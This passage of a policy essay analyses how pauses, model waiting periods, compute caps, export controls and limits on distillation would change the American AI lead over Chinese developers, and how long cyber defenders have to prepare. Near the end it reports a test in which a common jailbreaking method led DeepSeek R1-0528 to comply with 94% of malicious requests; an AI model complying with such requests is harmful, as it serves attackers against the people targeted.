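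A delay may also save time by preventing setbacks. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Suppose such a setback lasts three months. To save as much time as it uses, a six-week standstill would have to cut the chance of a setback by 46 percentage points, which is a large reduction. A delay that actually loses only three days would have to cut it by about 3 points.

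### Longer ways to slow down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His second essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI research starts to accelerate itself. Six full waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that delay at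 37 days.

While researchers wait to use a new model, they keep working with the best one already in use, which is only slightly behind. If the new model would make research 10% faster, for example, waiting 60 days to use it sets research back by about five and a half days. These setbacks add up over successive generations of models.

A limit on research compute has a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift compute from capability research to serving customers and to safety work, with auditors checking how the companies use it.

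| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts six weeks late, once (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model (Lifland) | 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
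| Capability research capped at 15% of compute (Larsen and Dean) | about a year | AI research accelerates itself explosively |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from one group, so the agreement is weak evidence that they're right. The delays for waiting periods also assume the rule applies throughout the acceleration.

A 60-day wait would use up about four months of a lead, which is more than most American companies have over one another, so it would have to bind all of them. The wait would fit within a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, but a one-year delay or the "extra year or two" that Gould and Bostock quote from Amodei's first essay would not. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that the United States probably can't do it without an agreement with China.

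### Followers that keep going and followers that slow down too

The arithmetic so far assumes that followers advance at the same speed whatever the leader does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on this assumption in September 2026 when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies do too, because they have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Tilmanr and Schaeffer add other American inputs, such as reinforcement learning environments that Chinese companies buy and researchers who return home.

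Parrack's estimates give a rough idea of how much followers depend on leaders. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable AI to help. A follower relying only on its own research would then move at about half the leader's speed and keep falling further behind. Chinese models haven't kept falling further behind, which suggests that roughly half of their progress comes from elsewhere, mostly from the leaders.

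The learning model in *Agreements Have a Clock* can show what this means for a pause. The table extends its example to three followers, each six months behind when every leader stops improving:

- The independent follower makes a month of frontier progress every month through its own research.
- The half-dependent follower makes half a month of progress by itself and also closes a twelfth of the gap each month.
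- The fully dependent follower does no research and closes a sixth of the gap each month.

| Leaders stand still for | Independent follower | Half-dependent follower | Fully dependent follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.6 months behind | 4.6 months behind | 4.7 months behind |
| 6 months | level | 1.1 months behind | 2.0 months behind |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 0.7 months behind |

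For a six-week pause, the assumption makes almost no difference at first. A year after the pause, however, the independent follower is 4.6 months behind, the half-dependent one 5.5 months and the fully dependent one 5.9 months.

Who is ahead at the end of a one-year pause depends on how much we assume followers rely on the leaders. The half-dependent follower catches up after about eight months, so Bessent's worry is reasonable for a long pause even if Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. These results apply only if all the leaders stop. Only Anthropic delayed its training run, so followers could keep learning from OpenAI and Google.

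A leader can also slow down without stopping. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's compute could therefore match the rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute, or research about 1.4 times as fast with 57%. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. This would preserve the lead even if the follower did not depend on the leader. It would fail if China pooled its chips in one project or if export controls collapsed, and Parrack considers both objections.

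### How long defenders have

The UK's AI Security Institute treats the lag of open-weight models as time to prepare. When a leader's model shows a new ability to attack computer systems, defenders have until a comparable model is free to download. The institute's estimate of the lag in cyber abilities suggests they have 4 to 7 months.

An organization that needs five months to repair its software would finish two months early if the lag is at the long end of that range and a month late if it is at the short end. Since finishing late does more harm than finishing early, it should plan for a lag of four months. Even that could be too long if attackers misuse a closed model before an open-weight one catches up.

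A backward lag is an especially poor guide to catch-up time after a sudden jump. Suppose the frontier has been rising by one point a month and a follower is six points behind, so its backward lag is six months. A leader then releases a model that is six points better than any before it. The follower is now 12 points behind, but its backward lag is still six months. At one point a month, it will need a year to match the new model, twice as long as someone relying on the backward lag would expect.

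Followers can also improve suddenly and catch up sooner than expected. scaling01's trend line predicted that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview in general capability. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after only 4.2 months, and Anthropic says it is similarly good at building exploits. The forecast would have badly misled a defender who cared about exploits.

Preparation time also depends on when defenders find out:

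preparation time = day anyone can download the follower's model − day defenders learn of the ability.

If defenders had learned of Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff began using it, they would have had about 5.6 months before Z.ai's announcement instead of 4.2. A follower's release plans can add a little more time. For example, Moonshot took 11 days to post Kimi K3's weights, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

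Giving defenders early warning is therefore often easier than lengthening the lag. If a leader gives defenders access to a model while withholding it from the public, the defenders have more time to prepare, even if followers catch up just as quickly.

### Policies that could lengthen the lag

Governments can restrict the chips that followers buy, and leaders can make their models and methods harder to copy. Anthropic argues that stopping export-control evasion and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

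The lag formula gives a rough test of that claim. Assume that followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute and trail by seven months, and that their catch-up rate stays the same. The lag then grows with the logarithm of the compute gap:

| Change | Effective compute gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 7 months |
| Export controls halve the followers' compute | 20 times | 9 months |
| Followers lose a threefold saving from distillation | 30 times | 10 months |
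| Both | 60 times | 12 months |

Both policies together would just reach the lower end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a gap of about 2,700-fold, so to reach it the policies would also have to slow the spread of ideas considerably. The threefold saving is an assumption based on Ho's guess that distillation saves a follower several times its compute.

Reports from late 2026 suggest the lag may already be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times China's compute.

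But nine months is well within the 4-to-14-month range that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro trailed by only about two months at release on the Progress Index. To show that a policy had worked, an analyst would have to measure the lag on the same scale before and after it, and preferably compare Chinese followers with American ones such as Meta, which export controls don't affect.

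Export controls have the clearest mechanism because they limit the chips followers can train on. Amodei supports three bills to tighten them, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Smuggling weakens the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen methods could hold China's gap to one or two years instead of four or five. That is a judgment about Chinese strategy, and the four or five years it starts from is much longer than the lags measured so far.

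Limits on distillation would also make a pause safer for the leaders. If the half-dependent follower in the earlier example could no longer learn from them, it would need 12 months rather than eight to close a six-month gap during a pause. Tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. But the evidence that it matters is still thin, because the alleged amounts of copying don't match the companies' rankings.

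Keeping methods secret can delay followers, but it can't hide that a method works, as the quick imitations of o1 showed. It also can't stop researchers from changing employers.

Protecting model weights prevents the worst case, which is losing the whole lead to theft. Parrack calls a lead illusory if a rival can steal it overnight, and doubts that the laboratories are on course to stop a determined state. Suppose a leader has a seven-month lead and a 25% chance of losing all of it to theft. Its expected lead is 7 × 0.75 = 5.3 months. If a six-week pause for security work reduced the chance of theft to 5%, the expected lead would be 5.6 × 0.95 = 5.3 months, so the leader would lose nothing on average. If the same reduction took only three days, the expected lead would rise to 6.6 months. These calculations somewhat overstate the value of security, because stealing the weights doesn't give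 a thief the skill to build the next model.

Withholding a model from release keeps followers from distilling it, which should lengthen the true lag, but it also makes the public lag look shorter. A government that judged the decision by the public lag could conclude that withholding the model had helped the followers.

### The case against a longer lag

Followers put pressure on the leaders' prices because models like DeepSeek V4 Pro can cost a small fraction as much to run. The further open-weight models fall behind, the more often customers have to pay the leaders' higher prices for tasks that open-weight models can't do.

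A longer lag would also hurt outside research. Scientists can examine an open-weight model's internal workings and retrain it, which the developer of a closed model rarely allows. At the frontier's current pace, a lag of seven months means that the models they study this way are about 8 ECI points below the frontier. With a lag of 12 months, the gap would be 14 points, and scientists would have to wait longer to study problems that appear only in the strongest models.

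A longer lag may also provide less security than it seems. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting weaker models but deploying them faster in robots, drones and weapons. Parrack replies that a ninefold advantage in compute lets the United States run about nine times as many AI workers, even if its models are no better. If he is right, the number of chips matters more than the lag, and that is a reason to favour export controls over secrecy.

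Anthropic says a larger lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a wide lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. A government that lengthens the lag to create time for safety work would need some way to ensure companies use the time for that work.

### Whether safety practice spreads as fast as capability

Amodei expects competition to spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and they want to hire the same people Anthropic does. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

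He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the leader's race to build stronger AI as well as its precautions. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice because it helps them get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

Safety ideas can spread quickly among leaders. In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. However, the accord is weaker evidence of spread than adoption by other developers would be.

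Followers have copied at least one precaution about as fast as they copy capabilities. Z.ai at first limited access to GLM-5.3, four months after Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have had its own reasons for this, unrelated to Anthropic's example. Limiting access to an open-weight model also protects people only until the developer publishes the weights.

Direct comparisons of safeguards show a much wider gap. In September 2025, CAISI tested models with malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking method. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%. R1-0528 had matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECI score three months after Claude's release. This shows that a developer can catch up in capability without catching up in safeguards, though one old model from one developer doesn't show how today's followers compare.

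A plausible reason for the difference is that a follower can pick up skills from a leader's outputs and papers, but many safeguards require continuing work, such as testing each new model, watching for misuse and protecting the weights. Customers may not pay extra for that work, and the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor how people use it once they have downloaded it.

Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to safety work and to publish nearly all of the code and results. Followers could then use the findings for free, but applying them would still take compute. A testing programme that takes 2% of a leader's compute would take 20% of the compute of a follower with a tenth as much.
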